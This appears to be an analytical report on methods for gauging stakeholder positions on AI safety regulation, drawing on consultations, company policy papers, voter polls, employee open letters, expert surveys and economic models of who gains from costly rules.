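Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted less demanding rules, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. But the average business still rated mandatory requirements as more than "important", only 0.54 points below the average NGO. A forecast that businesses would reject binding rules and NGOs would demand them would have been wrong about both groups.

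The high scores also suggest that the questions were too easy to agree with, since few organisations will tell the Commission that accuracy is unimportant. The written comments show the conflict more clearly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability would discourage innovation, while PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, wanted an outside body to check compliance instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had settled its position on the AI Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. Their firms had not necessarily answered the 2020 consultation, but the letter suggests that support for requirements in general may not extend to a particular text.

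Technology firms scored 4.06 on stringency and other businesses 4.22, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). This is weak evidence that the two groups wanted the same thing. Only about fifty of the business respondents were technology firms, and some had skipped questions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. On concern, technology firms varied more in their views and scored about 0.4 points lower than other businesses, though the difference in scores fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

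The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Between the weakest and strongest sectors on the researchers' index, the predicted business score fell from 4.4 to 4.1 for stringency and from 4.1 to 3.8 for concern. The researchers suggest that firms in the leading countries have more to gain from an open European market, while NGOs there have already seen more of the harms, but they did not test this explanation. Given this variation, an analyst has reason not to assume that businesses in one country hold the same position as those in another.

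The study offers limited evidence about frontier developers because the responses date from 2020, before Anthropic existed and more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Nobody asked respondents whether a government should be able to hold back a general-purpose model. The sample also consists of organisations that chose to reply, many of them based in Belgium, where lobbyists keep offices close to the EU institutions. Nobody has a list of all the organisations with a stake in AI policy, so the researchers could not check how much the respondents differed from the rest, and they are cautious about generalising.

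### The 10,068 comments on the US plan

The American consultation of 2025 was larger and less structured. The White House invited open-ended suggestions for an AI Action Plan and published 10,068 comments in April. That was too many for two coders to read closely, so Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify the comments and read 45 selected submissions themselves.

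They gave the model a long prompt with definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. It had to place each author in Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and to assign a primary and a secondary worldview from a list of six:

- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules;
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and data;
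- safety advocates, who give priority to severe risks;
- public interest AI, which stresses rights and inclusion;
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset.

Before the full run, the researchers compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched in about 99 per cent of cases for type of institution and about 85 per cent for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined the prompt to reduce confusion between overlapping worldviews. They later corrected a few labels by hand, including one that classed a Microsoft engineer's personal comment as Big Tech.

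The models' 99 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the comments fell into one category. Of the 9,583 comments that remained after filtering, 9,318 came from civil society, 249 from Small Tech and 16 from Big Tech. Two models assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on nearly 95 per cent of comments. If the models used the labels in roughly these proportions, 99 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.81. That is still good, but the task was fairly easy because the prompt named the sixteen Big Tech companies.

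The figure for worldviews needs more care, because both models worked from the same instructions and a faulty definition could lead them to agree on a wrong answer. One likely source of error is that the published prompt lists "containment" as typical of both safety advocates and national security hawks. Another is that it lists "compete with China" as typical of accelerationists, yet one of its rules assigns comments about American leadership in international competition to the hawks. Two models that followed that rule would agree, but both might misclassify a company that mentioned China mainly to argue for less regulation.

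Disagreement between the models is more informative because, if a comment has one correct label, at least one model was wrong in about 15 per cent of cases. But the researchers refined the prompt after this comparison, so the 85 per cent agreement does not measure the accuracy of the final labels, which may be better. They report no test against human-coded comments in their methods section. For such a test, two people would code a random sample of a few hundred comments, plus extra comments from companies because those are rare, without seeing the model's labels. A newer model would probably make fewer errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it would need the same test.

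The categories matter as much as the model. "Civil society" includes individuals, universities and advocacy groups, but also governments, JPMorgan, PepsiCo and every trade association, so a lobby group whose members are all technology companies counts towards civil society's average. The filter, which removed 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, has a similar problem. One of the researchers' examples of a removed comment called AI a scam with no place in America's future. That comment contains no policy proposal, but it expresses opposition, so an analyst measuring support should keep it.

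The finding that industry is divided is more secure because it rests mainly on the close reading, which covered all sixteen Big Tech submissions. Carvão and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed and competitiveness first. IBM and Microsoft also wanted restraint from regulators, but wrote more about trust, documentation and voluntary standards. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was nearly alone in stressing safety, and wanted a legal duty to test models if evidence emerged that they posed critical risks to national security.

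The companies also disagreed on openness. Meta opposed export controls on the published parameters, or weights, of open models, while Anthropic wanted to restrict exports of certain weights. The industry agreed most on preemption, which Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors requested.

This is consistent with the European result, because technology firms can differ little from other businesses on average and still disagree widely among themselves, particularly on questions the Commission did not ask.

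A worldview is also very different from a position on a particular bill. Meta appears among the accelerationists, the open innovators and the hawks, and Intel also appears in three groups. The label "safety advocate" describes Anthropic relative to the other respondents. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* judged the same Anthropic submission by how much it asked of the government and found "nothing particularly stringent". Both readings can be true, but only Transformer's would help someone guess how Anthropic would react to a demanding bill.

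### Five companies on release, audits and preemption

By 2026 the leading companies had published more specific proposals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2 November 2026) compares major policy statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is a useful starting point, but several of its entries change when checked against the companies' own papers, and those changes matter for a forecast.

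According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body in the Commerce Department, to become the government's main evaluator, but does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. They relied on two sources. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI asks Congress to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models. In the essay *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026) supports federal testing and independent audits but does not mention blocking releases.

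However, he refers readers to a longer blueprint that the company had published on 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that blueprint, CAISI would test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The correct code is therefore 2. Entering OpenAI's silence as a 3 would have grouped it with companies willing to let a court stop a model.

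The comparison makes Anthropic sound firmer than its framework does. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a new agency with explicit power to block the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" such models, and offered policymakers a range of options. An agency might impose fines or prohibit deployment itself, or it might have to sue. Policymakers could also begin with a lighter approach. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also uses the phrase "block or deter".

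The comparison's stronger wording may come from Dario Amodei's September essay, which it also used. This is a good reason to code each document separately. The framework covers codes 3 and 4. Anthropic's October draft bill then adopted the court route, which the company had listed as an option in June.

Google's proposal centres on a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private body funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards. Google does not say whether the FARO could block a release. The best code for this position is 2, with a note recording that omission.

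Meta and Microsoft are at opposite ends of the scale. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg rejects pre-release review and argues that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

Microsoft appears at 5 because it proposed licences for both models and the data centres that train them, but it did so in a 2023 paper that predates the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. In the 2025 submission that Carvão and colleagues read, Microsoft supported sector-specific regulation based on existing law. An analyst should treat the licensing proposal as a past position until Microsoft repeats it.

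The table gives the positions after these corrections.

| Company | Release control | Audits | Preemption of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 or 4 (June 2026); 3 (October draft) | Mandatory; evaluator publishes a review | Opposed unless federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals; narrow even then |
| OpenAI | 2 (June 2026) | Mandatory, every year, by a third party | Supported for frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists |
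| Google | 2 (June 2026); power to block unstated | Yearly check of procedures, with confidential reports; tougher audits possible later | No explicit position in its 2026 frontier proposals; supported in 2025 |
| Meta | 1 | Silent | None recorded in 2026; supported in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 5 (2023) | Testing tied to a licence (2023) | Criticises the patchwork of rules; no position on preemption recorded |

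Recording three of the five companies as "supports audits" would hide most of what they disagree about. Anthropic wants an independent evaluator to judge how dangerous a developer's models are and to publish any disagreement with the developer's own assessment. Google's plan would at first have auditors check only whether a company had followed its own procedures. The company could respond before the report became final, and the report would not be public. OpenAI would combine yearly compliance audits with periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. A bill that required published findings about risk would probably divide the three companies.

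The comparison lists random assignment among Anthropic's measures to keep assessors independent. The framework is more tentative here too, since Anthropic suggests that agencies "could" assign highly rated evaluators at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

Conditions also matter when reading positions on preemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both tie it to a federal law, but OpenAI wants state rules on frontier safety to give way once that law exists, while Anthropic would let Congress displace state rules only for the specific functions it had chosen to take over, and would preserve claims under state law. The Institute for Security and Technology also read OpenAI's blueprint as a plan to adopt the substance of state laws and then preempt the states.

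An analyst who records that an organization is silent on an issue should date the entry, because the organization may have taken a position earlier. In its newer paper, for example, Google writes that the federal government should ultimately lead on matters important to national security, and that Google has supported some state legislation. Neither statement commits it to a position on preemption. In 2025, however, Google explicitly asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. The newer paper doesn't withdraw that request, so the analyst should keep the 2025 position in the file and mark it as old.

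OpenAI's stated position partly matches the American AI Security Act. OpenAI accepts mandatory federal testing and, like the bill's sponsors, would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline. But its position conflicts with the bill's rule that a developer must carry out the reviewers' recommendations before deployment. An amendment to that rule would therefore test OpenAI's support better than the bill as a whole.

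### Finding out what the actors believe

An actor's position can change when its beliefs about the facts change, so the analyst also needs to know why the actor holds that position. In *cognitive mapping*, the analyst draws those beliefs as a diagram. Each idea is a point, and each claim that one thing increases or reduces another is an arrow marked plus or minus. The analyst can build the map from a document or draw it with an interviewee.

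The causal claims in Lehane's essay can be drawn as a small map. Lehane argues that differing state laws divert developers' money and staff from safety work, and that a consistent testing system would get advanced tools to trusted defenders sooner. On this map, an extra state law reduces safety even if its contents are sensible. Anthropic's framework treats strong state law as protection until Congress acts, so on its map such a law would increase safety. Evidence about how much money and staff time compliance takes could in principle change either company's position, but a general appeal to safety probably would not.

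The map records the argument an actor gives, including anything added for effect. Two analysts may also draw it differently, so they should compare their arrows as they would their codes.

*Q-methodology* is a way to find viewpoints that several people share. The researcher collects a few dozen statements from the debate, such as "Self-assessment by developers is not enough" or "A month's delay would cost the country its lead". Each participant sorts them into a grid running from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, with only a few places at each end. This limit forces participants to choose between statements, whereas a questionnaire lets them rate everything as "very important", as many respondents to the European consultation nearly did. The researcher then uses factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group participants who sorted the statements similarly.

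A Q study could show that a cloud company's engineers hold views closer to a safety group's than to those of the company's own lobbyists. A few dozen participants are enough because the study is designed to identify distinct viewpoints. The analyst needs an opinion survey to learn how common each viewpoint is.

Interviews are more flexible because the interviewer can ask which clause would make a company oppose a bill, what it expects its rivals to do, or why a paper leaves out preemption. A former official or a legislator's aide may describe what a company asked for in private. But interviewees have their own reasons to slant their answers, and people at AI companies may be bound by confidentiality agreements. Heymans and Heyman see the most promise in ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people making a policy and watches them work, but few AI companies are likely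 to admit an outsider to the meetings where they decide their lobbying positions.

### Strategic answers

The main threat to all this evidence is that actors answer strategically. A company may support a weak rule to head off a strong one, praise a bill it expects to fail, or demand a condition it knows legislators will not meet. Careful coding does not help, because coders can agree on what a statement says even when it misrepresents the actor's position.

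Several critics read the AI companies' papers this way. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn that industry participation is an important part of policymaking but can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to private ends at the public's expense. A Tech Policy Press critique argues that Google's white paper shapes the debate by separating harms that need a special regulator from those that can stay under existing law. Fudan University analysts say Anthropic's safety proposals may also reassure investors and strengthen its position against competitors.

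These readings are plausible, but a company can benefit commercially from a rule and still sincerely support it. Heymans and Heyman found few studies of hidden agendas, and they acknowledge that proving one exists is difficult. A forecaster only needs to judge whether the company will keep its position when a specific text comes up for decision, and other evidence can help with that.

Analysts can test a stated position by comparing what an actor tells different audiences. If its statements to investors, legislators and the public match, they are harder to dismiss as an appeal to one of those groups. Analysts can also look for detail. In June Anthropic could list several ways to stop a dangerous model without choosing one, but in its October draft bill it had to name an agency, a court and a threshold of harm. The draft is therefore better evidence of what the company would accept, though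 it may still be an opening position for negotiation.

Records not written for publicity are also useful. Lobbying disclosures do not show which side a company took, but legislators' staff or the amendments the company requested can sometimes reveal it. The analyst should also check how independent the sources are. OpenAI's preference for uniform rules appears in its blueprint, in Lehane's essay and in its remarks on the Massachusetts bill, but all three come from the same policy operation, so they are closer to one source than three.

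When the checks conflict, the analyst should keep both codes, with their dates and audiences, instead of averaging them. Google has described audits to the public as "voluntary" and to policymakers as possibly compulsory, and averaging the two would produce a position that Google has never taken. With both codes, a legislator drafting an audit clause can ask the company about the specific difference.

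## Measuring the views of employees, experts, customers and the public

Employees, business customers and voters can affect a safety measure without writing about it, because developers depend on their staff and paying customers, and legislators depend on votes. Most people in these groups publish no policy papers, and the few who answer a government consultation are probably not typical. Experts do publish their views, but those who write most may not represent their field. For all four groups, the analyst therefore needs a sample of opinions or a record of what people do.

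### Public support for safety rules

The AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI risk, asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78 per cent chose mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, while 8 per cent chose no regulation, under which users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. Voters also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 to 22 per cent. Among the eight questions on federal oversight, support was lowest for national-security testing, at 59 per cent. That question described roughly what the NSA would do under the American AI Security Act.

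The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 540 people. The estimates are less precise than the sample's size suggests because the institute had to weight some answers more heavily than others to match the electorate. The margin also excludes possible bias from recruiting respondents through online panels. People who volunteer for these panels may differ from other voters in ways that weighting does not correct.

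Other pollsters found opinion leaning the same way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

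Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence of support than an answer to a question that mentions no drawback. However, the question did not specify how long the delay would be or who would write the standards, which are the points on which companies and legislators disagree.

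### How wording changes the result

The AI Policy Institute's survey contains an unusually clear test of wording. It paired the same proposal, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, with two different alternatives.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

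Support for the ban differed by 42 points, ten times the margin of error. Each figure measures a preference between two options, so neither is the true level of support. For a forecast, the most useful question is one whose alternative resembles what will happen if the measure fails. If Congress rejects the American AI Security Act, the White House's voluntary framework will probably remain. The 65 to 22 per cent result for required over voluntary review is therefore more relevant than the 78 per cent who preferred standards to nothing.

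Questions about a pause show a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so more than a third must have supported both, although a developer could not do both at once. When Quinnipiac offered four options in a single question, only 30 per cent chose to stop development until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow it down. The surveys were almost a year apart, but much of the difference probably comes from letting people choose a slowdown instead of a pause.

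Polls on preemption seem to conflict because they offer respondents different options. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters by the industry group TechNet, 75 per cent wanted a single national AI policy. In the AI Policy Institute's later survey, only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, but another 50 per cent would let states regulate until Congress passed a law. Together, these two groups make up 66 per cent who could eventually accept national rules, which is fairly close to TechNet's figure. A company could cite the 75 per cent to support overriding state laws immediately, but most voters in the later survey rejected that.

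### International limits

Support is weaker for international limits, at least in the United States. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online in January and February 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83 per cent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, until the risks are better understood. Opinion split almost evenly when the question added international coordination, and support fell further when it said that the US would give up some control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 per cent.

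Fathom also asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, and 49 per cent chose coordination while 41 per cent chose American control. Coordination did much better as one of two options than as a single proposal with its drawback stated. People with doubts can reject a single proposal, but when given two options they have to compare it with something they may like even less. A Senate vote on a treaty is closer to the single proposal, since opponents can vote no without agreeing on an alternative.

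Support is higher in polls that do not mention a loss of control. The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26 per cent against. In Gallup's research with SCSP, a technology policy group, majorities favoured multilateral cooperation in developing AI, and only 19 per cent of Republicans wanted the US to work independently. However, that question was about building AI together, not agreeing to limit it.

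Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. This seems to conflict with Fathom's finding that support for governance weakens when American leadership is at stake. One explanation is that voters object more to foreign influence over American decisions than to losing a technological lead, but neither survey tested this directly. If that explanation is right, a domestic law that slows American companies would be easier to defend than a treaty that gives inspectors or an international body authority over them.

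### Support and salience

Salience is how much someone cares about an issue compared with other issues. If a measure has wide support but low salience, legislators who oppose it may lose few votes. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities a few days before the November election.

Suppose 80 per cent of voters support a bill and 10 per cent oppose it. If one supporter in fifty and one opponent in five would change their vote over the bill, those supporters make up 1.6 per cent of the electorate and those opponents 2 per cent. A legislator concerned only with re-election would then have a small reason to vote against the bill.

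Rating questions like those in the European consultation can hide how little people care about an issue compared with others. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Pollsters could learn more by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, or by asking whether they would reject a candidate they otherwise liked because of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show how they would vote.

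The AP-NORC poll also found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters who cared about AI therefore had little reason to switch parties over it. This could change quickly if voters came to associate one party with a popular safety law.

### What a choice experiment adds

An ordinary survey often cannot show which part of a proposal its supporters like. A choice experiment, or conjoint experiment, tests this by varying the parts at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

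Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their objective (people's safety or technological innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international). Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

A computer assigned the features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to be international. If respondents chose safety proposals more often, the objective must have been the reason. The same logic applies to the other two features, so one experiment can estimate the effect of all three.

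Respondents chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. They favoured government over companies, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each. In roughly 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so the objective could not affect the choice. Excluding those pairs, respondents appear to have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time. This is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 86 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll might suggest.

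The results for individual countries matter more for an international agreement than the average. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States are the two countries whose participation would matter most. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

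Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did, and government authority more strongly. Most legislators and senior officials belong to this group, so the average citizen's preferences may be a poor guide to theirs.

The experiment did not vary who else would join an agreement, what burdens it would impose or how anyone would verify compliance, and none of its proposals covered the release of frontier models. A researcher could add these features. One proposal might bind the US and its allies, delay new models by a month and rely on companies' own reports. Another might include China, delay models by six months and send inspectors to data centres.

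Such an experiment could also show whether the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose inspections raised support by 4 points, from 40 to 44 per cent, when China stayed out, and by 15 points, from 45 to 60 per cent, when it joined. Negotiators would then know that verification mattered mainly for an agreement with a rival. Estimating this kind of difference takes a larger sample than estimating the effect of one feature. Respondents would still not have heard a campaign against the agreement.

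### Employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known evidence of AI company employees' views is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including senior executives and workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). On 2 August, Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories.

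Some news coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) begins by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but then describes a request for an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone can support developing such tools without wanting to use them yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, and its statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to a need that may arise "at some point in the future". An analyst who coded the letter from the headline would overstate what its signatories agreed to.

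A count of signatures cannot show what share of staff agree. If 10,000 people were eligible to sign, 1,324 signatures would be 13 per cent of them, but the percentage would be far lower if the total included everyone at Google and Meta instead of only their AI researchers. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one sentence or never seen the letter, so even with 10,000 eligible people, the share who agreed could be anywhere from 13 per cent to nearly everyone.

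People may also sign an open letter more readily once they see colleagues' names on it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes an earlier letter on military AI, which argued that pressure on the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". That letter's organisers wanted to create solidarity. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many employees will act together in public than of what employees in general believe. For some forecasts, public action is more useful to measure, because a company's executives may respond to organised staff and ignore private doubts.

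To estimate the share of staff who agree, a researcher would need a random sample from a staff list and a way to protect people who fear being identified. A *list experiment* can provide that protection. Half the sample sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should be able to block my employer's models". If the average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer.

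This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error would be about 12 points, compared with about 3 if all 1,000 answered a direct question. The larger difficulty is getting the staff list, because the employer holds it and may not want the result published.

### Experts

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about good safety practice at companies trying to build AGI, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still cites their survey. Analysts should treat the survey as a record of past opinion, because it predates the state laws on frontier developers. A current survey should cover those laws and the bills that would replace them.

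Newer surveys have asked mostly about beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, so an average of their views would describe few of them.

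The least concerned experts in the survey were also the least familiar with safety concepts, so the survey argues for explaining those concepts better. That might help, but the survey cannot show that learning about safety makes experts more worried, because experts who are already worried have more reason to read about it. An experiment that gave the explanations to a random half of the participants could test whether they increase concern.

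The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts and published the results in 2026. Almost 70 per cent expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and respondents named regulatory capture as one of their main concerns. These answers belong in the perceptions column of an actor table. They suggest that many of these experts would distrust a rule written largely by the companies, but do not show how they would judge a particular bill.

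A survey meant to forecast expert support should quote the measure's text and report how many people it invited, how many replied and where they work. Such a survey is worthwhile because experts can lend a measure legitimacy. In Fathom's survey, 71 per cent of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, while 37 per cent trusted elected officials to do so.

### Business customers

Business customers could reward safer developers by paying them more, as some models of AI competition assume, or punish them by moving to a rival that releases products sooner. Surveys of the general public are weak evidence of which they would do. Gallup's work with Bentley University shows that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026. In Fathom's survey, nearly two-thirds of people used AI at least weekly, but large majorities also wanted stronger safeguards. People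 evidently use products that worry them, and a company's purchasing department may weigh the risks differently from the public.

Contracts are better evidence because buyers have to give something up. An analyst can look for tenders that require an independent audit and check whether the winning supplier charged more than its rivals. After OpenAI's security incident in July 2026, a researcher with access to sales records could also compare the change in spending by OpenAI's business customers with the change at other developers over the same months. A price cut or a new model in that period could also affect spending, so the comparison would need to allow for both.

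A choice experiment with purchasing managers could estimate how much more they would pay for safety. Each manager would choose between products that differed at random in price, accuracy and whether an outsider had audited them. If an audit raised a product's chance of being chosen by 6 percentage points and a 10 per cent price rise lowered it by 12, the audit would be worth a price rise of about 5 per cent, assuming that smaller price changes have proportionally smaller effects. Managers might choose differently when spending real budgets, so the analyst should check the estimate against actual contracts.

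| Group | Best available instrument | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Open letters, until someone can survey a random sample of staff confidentially | How many will support a specific text in public | The share who agree, and why others did not sign |
| Experts | Surveys that report whom they invited and who replied | Beliefs about risks and institutions | Support for a specific measure, unless the survey quotes it |
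| Business customers | Contracts, tenders and renewals | What buyers accept or pay for | Their reasons, and the effect of safety apart from price and quality |
| The public | Repeated surveys with varied wording, and choice experiments | Preferences between stated options, and which features drive them | Salience, unless asked separately, and reactions to a real campaign |

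## Working out who gains and who loses from a safety measure

Policy papers and surveys leave gaps in the table of positions. A cloud supplier may have said nothing about the American AI Security Act, and a developer's praise for a bill may be strategic. In both cases the analyst can infer a position from how the measure would affect the actor's costs, sales and rivals. The inferred position belongs in its own column beside the stated one, so that the analyst can spot mismatches and investigate them further.

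### Relative cost

Suppose audits and the staff to handle them cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 4 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. The smaller firm has much more reason to object, even if both say the same things about safety.

A safety measure can delay a developer as well as cost it money. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors. A 60-day review that applied only to the closed models would use up about half of that lead.

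Revenue thresholds exempt the firms that a fixed cost would burden most. The $500 million threshold in New York and Illinois does this, but it also means that a firm's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. A firm that grew from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in revenue but take on the $20 million in costs from the invented example. A fast-growing firm just below the threshold may therefore oppose a law that does not yet apply to it.

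Who a safety measure covers also depends on what its threshold measures. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), the Anthropic chief executive's June proposal would require tests of frontier models above a threshold of computing power. That could cover a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has any customers. The same start-up would be exempt from New York's law, so an analyst should not assume it takes the same position on both measures.

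Measuring the cost of a safety measure as a percentage of revenue can badly understate what open-weight developers would lose. They cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that requires either would in effect ban their product.

A firm's business model is only a starting guess about which measures it will support, and its signature on a public letter is better evidence. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter supporting permissive rules for open-weight models, and that Anthropic declined. OpenAI and Google both sell access to closed models, so they might be expected to favour restrictions on open ones. Yet in the same month, according to reporting that Tom's Hardware cites, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful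 Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI may distinguish between American and Chinese open models.

Finally, the analyst should count only the cost that a measure adds, since leading companies may already do much of what it requires. A firm that already spends $15 million of the hypothetical $20 million would pay $5 million more under the law, while a rival that had done nothing would pay all $20 million.

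Existing law works in a similar way. Meckling argues in *Home state effect* that state rules that force firms to absorb costs can change what those firms want from national policy and which lobbying coalitions they join. The state AI laws apply to most large American developers at once, so they probably make a similar federal law easier for all of them to accept without giving any one much of an advantage.

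### When a firm gains from a costly rule

A rule that raises a firm's costs can increase its profits if it raises a rival's costs by much more. Kennard used this idea in *The Enemy of My Enemy* to explain why some American companies lobbied for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill for carbon emissions. Alcoa, which had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70 per cent of its aluminium smelting, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which ran its one smelter on power generated mostly from coal, threatened to move to Mexico.

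Firms do not always know in advance that they will gain from a regulation. In 2004 Colorado's largest electricity provider, Xcel Energy, faced a renewable energy standard that the state's utilities had opposed. Xcel then found that the standard burdened competitors with older gas plants much more heavily, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter one. An analyst who calculated the costs correctly in 2004 might have predicted Xcel's later position but misjudged its position at the time.

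Kennard models two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The numbers here are invented, but they follow her equations. Let the market price be 100 minus the two firms' combined output, and let their only costs be what regulation adds to each unit. A firm's profit is then:

profit = (100 − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² / 9

| Firm's added cost | Rival's added cost | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
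|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,067 | 822 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,248 | 747 |

With an added cost of 6, the firm has an advantage over its rival but still earns less than it would without the rule. It gains from the rule only when its added cost is less than half its rival's. Knowing that a firm can comply more cheaply than its rival is therefore not enough to predict that it will support the rule.

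The cost advantage a firm needs to gain from a rule depends on how many firms are in the market and how many of them the rule binds. Kennard's general result implies that a bound firm gains if its added cost, divided by the average added cost of the other bound firms, is below (M − 1)/N, where M is the number of firms the rule binds and N is the number in the market.

| Firms under the rule | Competitors outside it | Firm gains if its added cost is below this share of the others' average |
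|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |

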